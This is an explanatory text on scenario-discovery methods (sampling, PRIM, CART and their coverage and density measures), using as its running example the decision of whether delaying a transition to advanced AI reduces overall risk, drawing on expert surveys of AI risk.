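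An analyst also has to check how a survey defines catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 categories of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of them at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is about 2.1% a year for a single category, enough to rule out every ten-year delay in the running example. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The world could suffer many such events and still make the transition, so the figure can't be used as λ in a model where catastrophe ends everything.

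### Estimates of the transition risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey to ask about the danger of advanced AI, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one version of the question, 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures. The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings, and the median for each was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

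The choice of respondents matters more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put an adapted version of the same question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about existential risk, so they are a poor guide to general opinion. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of the non-zero answers on extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. Individual public figures are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for Roman Yampolskiy, and cautions that people define "doom" differently.

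Some of this spread may come from unequal familiarity with the subject. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Their answers might deserve less weight for that reason, but the answers of people who study AI safety are not obviously better, because those people are more likely to have been worried before they began.

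In the running example, the range chosen for the transition risk strongly affects how often delay fails. If the risk is 5% and falls at 10% a year, a ten-year delay fails the comparison test at any hazard above 0.33%. If the risk is 50% and falls at the same rate, the delay fails only above 4.9%.

None of these questions measures p0, the risk of making the transition today. Respondents estimated the risk from AI whenever it comes, after whatever safety work people have done by then. Suppose a respondent answers 5%, expects the transition in 20 years and thinks the risk falls at 5% a year. The implied risk today is 13.6%, or 37% if the respondent thinks the risk falls at 10% a year. The answer may also include some chance that the transition never happens, which would push the implied risk higher still. An analyst who uses survey medians as p0 will therefore tend to understate it and make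 delay look worse than the respondents would think it.

### Evidence on the other two quantities

The evidence on δ is much weaker. None of these surveys asked how fast waiting lowers the risk, and the rates in Bostrom's and Binder's models are assumptions. The 2026 forecasts are somewhat relevant, though. The median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because policy and society have less time to adapt.

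The drop from 10% to 2% can't be reliably converted into a rate. It would imply a δ of 16% if slow progress amounted to a ten-year postponement, but the slow scenario only describes AI in 2030 as a capable assistant to human workers. Part of the lower risk may come from worlds in which nobody has made the transition by 2100, and those worlds provide no evidence about how much safer a later transition would be. It would be better to ask people for the risk of a transition today and the risk of one after ten more years of safety work. Answers of 10% and 5% would imply a δ of 6.9%. Until somebody asks, the range for δ has to be wide, and it should extend below zero to include pauses that increase risk.

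For V, Bostrom uses 1,400 years in most of his paper but also considers 60, for the case where medicine still can't deal with ageing. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters in a later round of the institute's survey expected rapid AI progress to raise life expectancy by ten years. This is a weak guide to V, because rapid progress is not the same as superintelligence. But if the average person, with 40 years left, gained only ten more from the transition, V would be 50.

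A V that low changes the result for individuals. At a hazard of 2.5% and a transition risk of 10% falling at 10% a year, a ten-year delay gives the average person 46.4 years, while transitioning immediately gives 45. At a V of 60 years, the delay gives slightly less than an immediate transition, 53.9 years against 54, and at 1,400 years it gives far less. So the claim that the delay always fails at a hazard of 2.5% holds only for people who expect the transition to give them much more than a couple of extra decades. The individual sample should include values of V on both sides of 59 years, the break-even point in this case.

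### Drawing the sample

After choosing the ranges, the analyst needs a set of futures that covers them. A grid with ten values for each of the four uncertain quantities has 10,000 futures, which is manageable. But the grid grows tenfold with every quantity added, and RAND's study of terrorism insurance had 17 such quantities. Drawing every value at random avoids this problem, though a small sample can leave parts of a range almost empty by chance.

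Latin hypercube sampling prevents such gaps, and simulation packages such as Vensim offer it as a standard option. To draw five futures, the analyst cuts each range into five equal slices, picks one value at random within every slice, and then shuffles the values of each quantity before combining them. With a hazard between 0 and 1% and a risk-reduction rate between 0 and 20%, one result might be:

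| Future | Hazard | Risk-reduction rate | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 9% | Passes |
| 2 | 0.31% | 1% | Fails |
| 3 | 0.52% | 14% | Passes |
| 4 | 0.70% | 18% | Passes |
| 5 | 0.94% | 6% | Fails |

*An illustrative sample, with a transition risk of 10% and very large V, under the comparison test.*

The five futures cover each fifth of every quantity's range exactly once, but they don't cover every combination of quantities. None of them combines a low hazard with fast progress, for example, and only a larger sample would reliably include such combinations.

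Hadjimichael, Quinn and Reed (2021), in *Evaluating the consistency of inferred multi-actor vulnerabilities to agricultural water shortages*, used the method on a model of the Upper Colorado River Basin. They varied 14 factors. For example, demand for water could rise or fall by up to 50%, and reservoir storage could shrink by up to 20%. They drew 1,000 combinations and ran each one ten times with different random weather, for a total of 10,000 runs of 105 years each. The timing model doesn't need repeated runs because its formula gives the probability of success directly.

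How many futures to draw depends on how rare the failures are. If 39% of futures fail, a random sample of 1,000 will usually come within two percentage points of that figure. If only 2% fail, the same sample contains about 20 failures, too few to locate the boundaries of a four-dimensional region. The timing model runs so quickly that there is little reason to keep the sample small.

The choice of scale has a larger effect. Suppose the hazard ranges from 0.01% to 1%. A uniform scale gives equal intervals equal numbers of futures, so only 9% of the sample has a hazard below 0.1%. A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold increase an equal number, so half the sample falls below 0.1%. With δ uniform from 0 to 20% and a transition risk of 10%, the ten-year delay fails in 40% of futures on the uniform scale and 15% on the logarithmic one. A logarithmic scale makes more sense for the hazard, because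 the forecasters disagree about its order of magnitude. A logarithmic scale can't be used for δ if δ's range includes zero or negative rates.

### Inputs that move together

The shuffle in Latin hypercube sampling treats the quantities as independent, but here they probably are not. A world of hostile great powers could have both a high background hazard and slow progress on safety, since its governments would share less research.

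Suppose the hazard lies between 0 and 1% and δ between 0 and 20%, and the two are completely tied together, so that the most dangerous world has no safety progress and the safest has the fastest. The share of futures in which the ten-year delay fails rises only from 39% to 40%, but the share in which the delay is more than five percentage points worse than going at once triples, from 5% to 15%. If danger instead spurred more safety research, so that the highest hazard came with the fastest progress, the delay would fail in only 12% of futures and never by as much as five points.

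A strong link also makes the cause of failure harder to identify. In the sample where danger and slow progress go together, "safety progress below 8% a year" and "hazard above 0.6%" pick out the same futures, so no algorithm could tell from that sample which of the two a government should worry about.

Treating linked quantities as independent can also create futures nobody believes in. The median superforecaster's risk from AI was 0.38%, and the hazard left over from Ord's figures is 0.07% a year. Combining these two numbers makes a ten-year delay fail at every rate of safety progress, because the wait alone adds more risk than the transition carries. Yet with safety progress of 2.5% a year, the delay passes on the superforecasters' figures alone and on Ord's alone. When estimates come from people, it is safer to keep each person's answers together, or at least to check whether a failure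 depends on mixing them.

### Why the share of failures is not a probability

The share of futures in which the delay fails depends on how the futures are sampled. A failure rate of 39% across 10,000 futures therefore doesn't mean that the delay has a 39% chance of failing, though readers may easily take it that way. The cases in the table differ only in how the hazard is drawn.

| Hazard | Delay fails | More than five points worse than going at once |
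|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 0.1% | 2% | 0% |
| Logarithmic, 0.01% to 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Uniform, 0 to 1% | 39% | 5% |
| Uniform, 0 to 5% | 88% | 76% |

*Share of futures, for a ten-year delay, a transition risk of 10%, very large V and δ uniform from 0 to 20%. Illustrative arithmetic.*

Between the first row and the last, the analyst has only added more futures with a high hazard, where the delay fails. The world and the model are the same. Hadjimichael and colleagues similarly warn that the frequencies in their own charts are conditional on the ranges and distributions they sampled.

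This leads to a serious objection to the whole method. Any sample gives some regions more futures than others, and this affects the results, even though the method's supporters say they can explore the futures without assigning probabilities to them. Choosing a uniform distribution is also an assumption about probabilities. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, for example, the decision-maker considers seven equally likely levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%. Their average is 50%, which is ten times the median in the 2023 survey of researchers.

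Julianne Quinn and colleagues tested the objection on the Upper Colorado in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020). Hundreds of people and organisations hold rights to the river's water, and in a shortage the holders of older rights come first. The researchers assessed these users' vulnerability with four different samples of future conditions. One was centred on recent history, one drew on climate projections, one on reconstructions of the distant past, and the last spanned the other three. The ranking of users by robustness and the factors that mattered most both differed between the samples. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the choice of factors to monitor could "vary starkly" with the design.

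The same thing happens with a ten-year delay. If the hazard is at most 0.1%, the delay fails only when safety progress is slower than about 1% a year, so an analyst would tell the government to watch the research. If the hazard can be as high as 5%, more than 80% of the sample fails at any rate of progress up to 20% a year, so an analyst using the same model would tell the government to watch the hazard.

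An analyst can make the ranges wide enough to include every value that anyone seriously defends. This prevents the analyst from hiding a failure by leaving it out, as the agencies did when they assumed Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. But the width also affects the results. Widening the range of hazards from 1% to 5% more than doubled the share of failures.

Analysts can also repeat the search with other samples. Patrick Reed, one of Quinn's co-authors, concedes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems, and he recommends exploring different experimental designs as well. This takes little extra work in the timing problem. One sample could follow the superforecasters, another Ord, and a third could span both. A finding that appears in all three doesn't depend on whose ranges the analyst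 chose. Findings that appear in only one are still worth reporting as specific to that sample's ranges. Analysts can often avoid new runs by giving some of the existing futures more weight, provided that the original sample was wide enough to cover the new ranges.

The best protection is to report boundaries instead of shares. With a transition risk of 10% falling at 10% a year, the ten-year delay fails when the hazard is above 0.68%, by the formula for the comparison test. This boundary is the same for every sample in the table. Readers can use it whether they think the hazard is 0.07% or 1%, and anyone who trusts a probability distribution can apply that distribution afterwards.

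In most models, though, the boundary can't be derived on paper, so an algorithm has to find it by counting failures and successes in different parts of the sample. Those counts depend on the ranges, and so do coverage and density, the measures of how good a box is. An analyst who samples hazards only up to 0.1% will also never discover that the delay fails at 0.7%.

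## Finding the failure regions with PRIM

*Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999) introduced the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), a general way to find regions of a dataset where some quantity is unusually high. In scenario discovery, that quantity is a label that equals 1 for futures where the strategy fails and 0 for all others, so its average over a region is the share of futures there in which the strategy fails. PRIM is still the predominant algorithm for this work, according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026).

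The running example is a good first test because the formula for λ* already gives the true boundary. With very large V, a hazard uniform from 0 to 1% and a risk-reduction rate uniform from 0 to 20%, the ten-year delay fails the comparison test in 39.2% of futures. All figures for the example are illustrative and calculated from exact areas, so a real run with randomly drawn futures would give slightly different ones.

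### Peeling

PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice off each end of each quantity's range and checks what share of the remaining futures fail. With two quantities there are four possible cuts. If each slice holds 5% of the futures, the first round looks like this:

| Slice removed | Failures within the slice | Failures among the remaining futures |
|---|---|---|
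| Lowest hazards (below 0.05%) | 1% | 41.2% |
| Fastest risk reduction (above 19% a year) | 9% | 40.7% |
| Slowest risk reduction (below 1% a year) | 95% | 36.2% |
| Highest hazards (above 0.95%) | 100% | 36.0% |

Removing the futures with the lowest hazards leaves the highest share of failures in the box, so PRIM makes that cut and not the other three. It then repeats the comparison on the smaller box, with each slice holding 5% of the remaining futures.

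The next four cuts also remove low hazards, raising the lower limit to 0.23%. By then the slice with the lowest hazards is about 13% failures, while the slice with the fastest risk reduction is about 12%, so the sixth cut removes risk-reduction rates above 19%. PRIM then switches back and forth between cutting the two quantities, and the box shrinks towards the corner where the hazard is high and risk reduction is slow.

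The analyst sets the slice size. Statisticians call a search with small slices patient because each cut does little to limit the later ones. It takes about 14 cuts of 5% to halve the box, and at each one PRIM can switch to a different quantity. An impatient search might halve the box at once by removing all hazards below 0.5%. In the remaining box, 65% of futures fail, and they make up 82% of all the failures. Thirteen cuts of 5% reach the same 65% but keep 86% of the failures. The gain is small here because there are only two quantities and the boundary of the failure region is smooth. It could be larger where failure depends on a combination of several quantities that a bad early cut would hide.

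Thin slices need a large sample. Once a box is down to 200 futures, a 5% slice contains ten of them, and two or three chance failures can decide which cut looks best.

The rule for choosing a cut also needs care when slices differ in size. Suppose the analyst of a pause on AI adds a yes/no question, such as whether the pause covers hardware, and 500 of 1,000 futures have each answer. PRIM can only cut on this question by removing all 500 futures with one answer. If that raises the share of failures from 39% to 50%, the rule selects this cut over a slice of 50 futures that raises the share to 41%, even though the thin slice gains more for each future removed. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) describes two alternatives that Friedman and Fisher suggested. One divides the increase in the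 share of failures by the number of futures removed. The other also multiplies the result by the number that remain. When Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested these more lenient rules on published cases, they got better descriptions of the failures. In the two-quantity example, every slice has the same size, so all three rules choose the same cut.

After peeling, PRIM tries adding thin slices back at each edge, a step called pasting, and keeps any that raise the share of failures in the box. This can undo an early cut that later cuts have made unnecessary. Here pasting changes nothing, because after 30 cuts the box is 97% failures and the slices just outside it are about 73% failures, so adding one back would lower the share.

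### Coverage, density and interpretability

Peeling produces a whole series of boxes, from the full sample down to a small corner of it. Analysts compare them on three measures, two of which have exact definitions:

coverage = failing futures in the box / all failing futures

density = failing futures in the box / all futures in the box

In a sample of 10,000 futures from the running example, about 3,916 fail. The box "hazard above 0.3% and risk reduction below 10% a year" contains 3,500 futures, of which about 2,780 fail. Its coverage is 2,780/3,916, or 71%, and its density is 2,780/3,500, or 79%. Machine learning researchers call these measures recall and precision.

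A box with low coverage misses many of the futures in which the delay fails, while a box with low density includes many in which it would have worked. Either measure alone is easy to maximise, since a box containing the full sample has 100% coverage and a box around a single failing future has 100% density.

Interpretability has no agreed formula. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, treats it as decreasing with the number of boxes and the number of quantities they restrict. Counting restrictions is crude, because a limit such as "hazard above 0.3%" may be much easier to understand than a limit on an obscure parameter, but it at least penalises long rules. Ter Horst and colleagues cite a recommendation from the scenario planning literature to use no more than three or four regions, each described by two or three uncertainties.

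Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, points out that PRIM maximises only density of the three, and that the analyst considers coverage and interpretability only afterwards, when picking a box. An analyst who accepts the last box in the series will therefore tend to get one that is very dense but too small.

### Choosing a box from the trade-off curve

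The usual aid is a graph with coverage on one axis and density on the other, and one point for each box that the peeling produced. For the running example, some of the points are:

| Cuts made | Hazard above | Risk reduction below | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 100% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.23% | no limit | 97% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.30% | 17.1% | 90% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.43% | 12.6% | 73% | 80% |
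| 30 | 0.56% | 9.8% | 53% | 97% |

The first five cuts raise density by ten points and lower coverage by three. Between the twentieth and thirtieth cuts, density rises by 17 points and coverage falls by 20. Some curves have a clear corner beyond which further cuts lose a lot of coverage for little gain in density, and the analyst can stop there. This curve bends gradually, so where to stop depends on what the decision-maker wants to use the box for.

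Three boxes with rounder limits, chosen by hand, show the range of possibilities:

| Box | Share of sample | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard above 0.3% | 70% | 94% | 53% |
| Hazard above 0.3%, risk reduction below 10% a year | 35% | 71% | 79% |
| Hazard above 0.4%, risk reduction below 5% a year | 15% | 38% | nearly 100% |

The widest box is most useful to governments outside it. It contains 94% of the failures, so a ten-year delay is rarely worse than going at once if the background hazard is below 0.3% a year, which puts a government outside the box. A government inside the box would learn little, because the box contains barely more failures than successes.

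The middle box means that a ten-year delay is usually worse than going at once if the hazard is above 0.3% a year and safety work lowers the transition risk by less than 10% a year. This is probably the best single description of when the delay fails, and a government could use it to decide what to investigate before committing. However, it doesn't cover more than a quarter of the failures. Most of these occur at hazards high enough to make the delay fail even when safety work goes well.

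The smallest box gives the rule "Do not wait ten years if the hazard is above 0.4% a year and safety work lowers the risk by less than 5% a year." This rule covers only 38% of the failures, but it almost never raises a false alarm, which matters if the government would cancel the delay because of it. Raising the hazard limit from 0.4% to 0.43% would remove the last few successes from the box, leaving a density of 100%. Analysts who gave the same futures different weights would still get 100%, whereas they could disagree about a density of 79%.

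A single box can't have both 100% density and high coverage in this example, because the true boundary is a curve and a box has square corners. The largest box that contains only failures spans hazards above about 0.62% and risk-reduction rates below about 8.5%, and it covers 42% of all failures.

The box after 20 cuts has a coverage of 73% and a density of 80%, slightly better than the middle hand-picked box on both measures. Even so, most people would rather remember "0.3% and 10%" than "0.43% and 12.6%", and the simpler numbers are worth losing a point or two on each measure. Bryant notes that no all-purpose formula exists for weighing the three measures against each other, which is why he recommends showing users many candidate boxes. An analyst could still pick the box that best suits their argument, so it makes sense to publish the curve along with the chosen box.

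### When the transition risk and V also vary

So far the risk of a transition today has been fixed at 10%. Suppose it is also uncertain and uniformly distributed between 0 and 40%, while the other two quantities keep their ranges. The share of futures in which the delay fails then drops from 39% to 26%, because safety work has more risk to remove when the transition is more dangerous.

In the new sample, the middle box's density falls from 79% to 46% because the box now includes many futures in which the transition is so risky that ten years of even slow progress is worth having. A much simpler rule, "transition risk below 10%", does better, with a coverage of 67% and a density of 70%. Adding "hazard above 0.3%" raises the density to 86% but lowers the coverage to 57%.

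A ten-year delay is usually worse than going at once if the transition is already fairly safe and the world outside it is not. The rule sets no limit on the rate of safety progress, δ, though further cuts would add one because the rate still matters. But when the transition risk is 3% or 4%, even perfect safety research can't reduce it enough to offset ten years of exposure to outside risks. A government that had studied only the 10% case might have spent its research budget on measuring δ when measuring today's transition risk would have been more useful.

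V works differently, because it matters only when it is fairly small. With the transition risk back at 10%, the share of futures that fail depends on V as follows:

| Value of a successful transition | Futures in which the ten-year delay fails |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0% |
| 200 years | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 28% |
| Very large | 39% |

When V is 100 years nothing fails, because even at the highest hazard in the sample people can expect to live 100 years without a transition. If V varied along with the other quantities, PRIM would therefore cut off its low values and add a condition to the rule such as "and a successful transition is worth at least several hundred years". The analyst could drop this condition when writing for people who think V is enormous, since for them it is always true, but it may be the most important condition in the rule for a sample of individuals.

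PRIM removes a fixed share of the futures at each step rather than a fixed width, so it finds the same box whether the analyst records V in years or in logarithms of years. But the way the analyst sampled V does matter, because if most of the sample has a V of millions of years, only a few slices will contain the low values at which the delay starts to look better.

Each extra uncertain quantity adds two candidate slices to every round, which takes little extra computing time. The bigger problem is that the final rule may include conditions that arose by chance. With four uncertain quantities, a box may end up with four conditions, and the analyst has to test which ones the data support.

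### Finding a second box

When failures have more than one cause, as they often do, no single box describes them well, so the analyst repeats the search. After choosing a box, the analyst removes all the futures inside it, including the successes, then peels and pastes again on the remaining futures. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to such methods, calls this the covering stage.

In the two-quantity example, suppose the analyst first takes the middle box (hazard above 0.3% and risk reduction below 10% a year). Of the 6,500 futures outside it, about 17% fail, and most of these failures have fast safety progress but a very high hazard. The rule "hazard above 0.8%" picks out 1,000 of the remaining futures, and about 800 of them fail.

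Together the two boxes have a coverage of 91% and a density of 80%. This is a large improvement over a single box from the peeling series, which had about the same coverage but a density of only 59%. The two boxes still combine into a short rule that a ten-year delay is usually worse than an immediate transition if the hazard is above 0.8% a year, or if it is above 0.3% and safety work lowers the risk by less than 10% a year.

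About two thirds of the failures outside both boxes have a hazard below 0.3% and a risk-reduction rate of no more than about 3% a year. A third box could capture some of them, but it would add another clause to the rule to cover about 6% of the failures, and in most of those the delay loses by only a small margin. A footnote saying that a delay without safety progress achieves nothing would work just as well.

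The second search covers only the futures outside the first box, so the density of the second box excludes any futures that fall in both. Among all futures with a hazard above 0.8%, including those in the first box, the share of failures is higher, at about 90%.

### Waits that are too long and too short

The comparison test suits PRIM because the failures under that test all lie on one side of a boundary. Under the regret test, failures usually lie on both sides of a band of successes, and searching for both groups at once can go wrong.

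In the earlier case with a transition risk of 40% falling at 10% a year, the ten-year delay passed at hazards between about 0.45% and 3.9%. If the hazard ranges from 0 to 5%, about 31% of futures fail: 9% at the bottom of the range, where the delay is too short, and 22% at the top, where it is too long. PRIM can remove a slice from either end, but either slice contains only failures, so removing it lowers the density of failures to about 27%. To isolate the futures where the delay is too long, PRIM would have to remove all those where it is too short before it could remove the successes in the middle.

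The remedy is to run PRIM twice, counting only waits that are too long as failures in one run and only waits that are too short in the other. Each run then has successes at one end of the range, which PRIM can cut away.

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen describe this as the current practice whenever model runs fall into more than two classes. They note that each search ignores the other class, so the two boxes can overlap, and a future in the overlap could belong to either class. They consider this less serious when the aim is a robust policy than when analysts want to write distinct stories about the future. Their modification of PRIM can search several classes in one run by looking for boxes whose contents mostly belong to the same class. In the timing problem, an overlap would mean advising a government to wait both more and less. But analysts could easily find the fault by using the model to calculate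 the best delay for every future in the overlap.

### Bryant and Lempert's renewable energy case

In a 2010 article, Bryant and Lempert demonstrated scenario discovery on a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to find the conditions under which the policy would be unacceptably expensive. According to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, Bryant and Lempert varied nine inputs to an existing simulation model that calculated costs and greenhouse gas emissions. The inputs included the supply of cheap biomass, the cost and yield of biofuel, and how strongly drivers and oil producers respond to prices.

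Bryant later shared the data, and the EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the search step by step. The EMA Workbench is a Python package for exploratory modelling, and ter Horst and colleagues call its version of PRIM the most widely used. Bryant wrote the other well-known version, sdtoolkit, for the statistical language R. He added coverage to the statistics PRIM reports, along with a trade-off curve and diagnostics to help users judge how much to trust a box. The two programs choose cuts by slightly different rules and break ties differently, so the tutorial's figures differ a little from those in the 2010 article. According to the tutorial, the conclusions are the same.

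The data contain 882 runs, and the policy is too expensive in 89 of them, so the starting density is about 10%. The tutorial uses slices of 10%, to match the original analysis. Without intervention, the program maximizes density alone and peels down to a box of 45 runs, all of them failures. This box covers only 51% of the failures and takes six conditions to define.

Following Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial goes back along the curve to an earlier box with four conditions:

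| Input | Range in the sample | Limit in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of cheap biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons | below 756 |
| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | above −0.42 |
| Backstop price of biomass | $90 to $200 per ton | above $150 |
| Production cost of biofuel | $67 to $134 per unit | above $73 |

The elasticity measures how much demand for transport falls when its price rises, so a value near zero means people keep travelling and pay more. The backstop price is roughly what further biomass costs once the cheap supply runs out.

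This box contains 87 runs, of which 67 are failures, for a coverage of 75% and a density of 77%. The limit on production cost excludes only about the cheapest tenth of its range, and a significance test gives no good reason to keep it. Without that limit, the box grows to 95 runs and 68 failures. Coverage rises slightly to 76% and density falls to 72%, which is acceptable for a rule with three conditions instead of four. The policy becomes too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, replacement supplies cost a lot and people don't cut back on transport as prices rise. The rule doesn't use the other six inputs.

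That leaves 787 runs outside the box, including 21 failures. In the tutorial's search of these runs for a second box, the best candidate scores 0.35, well below the user's minimum of 0.8, so the program rejects it. (The tutorial calls this score coverage, but it is presumably density, because 0.35, at the precision printed, doesn't give a whole number of failures out of either the remaining 21 or the total of 89.) The remaining failures are too few or too scattered for a simple rule. A government that relied on the first box would know how most of the expensive futures come about, and that nearly a quarter have some other explanation.

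## Checking the boxes and choosing another algorithm

A box can only approximate the curved boundary between success and failure for the ten-year delay, because its sides can't slope. With a transition risk of 10% today, the break-even hazard rises from 0.20% a year if the risk falls at 2% a year to 0.92% if it falls at 20%.

Other kinds of rule follow the curve more closely. The table shows how several perform on the sample from the PRIM search, which covers hazards of 0 to 1% and risk-reduction rates of 0 to 20%.

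| The ten-year delay fails if | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| the hazard is above 0.3% and risk reduction is below 10% (one box) | 71% | 79% |
| the same, or the hazard is above 0.8% (two boxes) | 91% | 80% |
| the hazard is above 0.67% and risk reduction is below 13%, or the hazard is below 0.67% and risk reduction is below 5% (decision tree) | 81% | 82% |
| the hazard is more than a fifteenth of the risk-reduction rate (ratio) | 87% | 91% |
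| the hazard is more than 0.2% plus a twenty-fifth of the risk-reduction rate (sloping line) | 94% | 92% |
| the hazard added up over ten years is more than the drop in transition risk, in percentage points | 100% | 91% |

*Illustrative arithmetic from exact areas, for a transition risk of 10% and very large V, under the comparison test.*

### Rules that follow the curve

The decision tree in the table comes from Classification and Regression Trees (CART), the usual alternative to PRIM. CART splits the whole sample in two at the limit that best separates failures from successes, then splits each part again. It scores a split by Gini impurity, which is 2q(1 − q) for a region where a share q of the futures fail, and is zero if all or none of them fail. The first split here, at a hazard of 0.67%, lowers the average impurity from 0.48 to 0.33. One more split on each side gives four regions, and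 in two of them most futures fail. Further splits would trace the curve in smaller steps but would make the rule longer.

A single condition on the ratio does better than either box rule. It works because the break-even hazard rises with the risk-reduction rate, although not in exact proportion. It is 1/10 of the rate when the rate is 2%, but only about 1/22 when the rate is 20%. The ratio also leaves out today's transition risk. If that risk varies from 0 to 40%, the same rule's coverage drops to about 68% and its density to 48%.

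The last rule in the table performs much better. In the running example, the risk drops by 6.3 percentage points in ten years, so the rule puts the limit at a hazard of 0.63% a year, close to the exact 0.68%. When V is very large, the rule never misses a failure, because the exact limit on the total hazard, λ*T, is always at least as large as the drop in risk. It only makes mistakes in futures where the delay narrowly succeeds, which it can wrongly classify as failures. If today's risk varies from 0 to 40%, the density is still 91%.

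That rule came from looking at the equations, not from an algorithm. Finding such a rule this way is easy with three quantities and may be impossible with 17. But an analyst who suspects that some combination of quantities matters can calculate it for every future and give it to PRIM as another input. PRIM can then put a limit on the combination, and the result is still a box.

*Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal et al., 2013) introduced PCA-PRIM, which automates part of this. Before running PRIM, it uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the failing futures are most spread out, then rotates the axes to match. In the running example, with each quantity scaled to its range, the main direction rises by 0.04 points of hazard for every point of risk reduction, the same slope as the line in the table. PCA-PRIM should therefore get close to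 the line's 94% and 92%.

According to *Thinking Outside the Box* (Ter Horst, 2025), Dalal and colleagues found that rotation raised the harmonic mean of coverage and density by 37% on synthetic data and by 16% on a policy model. Rotated rules can be harder to explain, though. Most people could follow "0.2% plus a twenty-fifth of the risk-reduction rate", since both quantities are yearly rates, but a rotated rule for the biofuel policy might add dollars per ton to an elasticity. In a study of the copper market, the rotated boxes were more accurate, but non-technical stakeholders had trouble understanding them. One compromise is to rotate only within groups of related inputs. A single rotation also can't follow a boundary that runs in several directions, such as a ring.

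Logistic regression would also draw a straight line through the running example. It models the logarithm of the odds of failure as a weighted sum of the inputs, so each future gets a score between 0 and 1. A government that wanted few false alarms could act only on scores above 0.95. The score estimates a share of sampled futures, not the real chance of failure. Adding a squared term would let the line bend, but few people could apply the resulting formula in their heads. Reed Group's *Intro to Scenario Discovery*, a set of training exercises, covers logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees and don't produce a short, readable rule. Ter Horst and colleagues think it is still unclear how logistic regression compares with PRIM.

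### How the algorithms compare in published tests

Lempert, Bryant and Bankes made an early comparison of PRIM and CART in *Comparing Algorithms for Scenario Discovery* (2008). They tested both algorithms on four simple shapes, first in three dimensions and then in ten, so that they could check the results against known answers. Neither algorithm was superior, according to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's summary. PRIM could restrict too many inputs or put two separate regions in one box, although a user could correct this. CART could produce too many boxes, some of them lopsided. Ter Horst adds that CART did about as well as PRIM on simple problems but less well in higher dimensions.

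Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared three approaches on 286 runs of a model of the world economy. An earlier study had sorted the runs into five types of future by how hard it would be to cut emissions and adapt to climate change, with a sixth group for the rest. Running PRIM separately for each type gave five boxes. A version of PRIM that used Gini impurity to handle all the types together gave seven, and CART gave 15.

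The five separate boxes varied in quality. One held 21 runs of its type and only three others, while another held just 13 of the 28 runs it was meant to describe. The Gini version found no good explanation for the type that separate PRIM had described best. CART's purest boxes were small, and one of the best held only 16 of the 286 runs. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found no method clearly best and suggested using all three. CART found exactly the same box as separate PRIM for one type and as the Gini version for another, and an analyst can put more trust in a box that two algorithms find.

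Such comparisons used different test cases, so ter Horst and colleagues built a common set in 2026. It has eight shapes: a rectangle, a barbell, a ring segment, a wave and a star in two dimensions, and a barbell, a ring segment and a saddle in three. None has all its edges parallel to the axes, and most are curved. The researchers relabel some points outside each shape as inside, most often near the edge, to imitate the blurred boundaries of real models. They can also add meaningless random inputs, up to a total of 30, to test whether an algorithm ignores them.

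They used this set to test an oblique decision tree called HHCART(D). An ordinary tree splits on one input at a time, but an oblique tree can split along a sloping line, so it should suit rotated shapes. They compared it with PRIM and CART on two of the shapes, with 10,000 points and moderate blurring in each.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions found | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle turned 45 degrees | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
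| Rectangle turned 45 degrees | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle turned 45 degrees | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The oblique tree split the rectangle into two regions, although four sloping lines would have enclosed it exactly. On the barbell, the tree needed four sloping limits to define its single region. A deeper tree reached 83% on both measures, with three regions and seven sloping limits. PRIM put one box around each end of the barbell and left out the bar between them.

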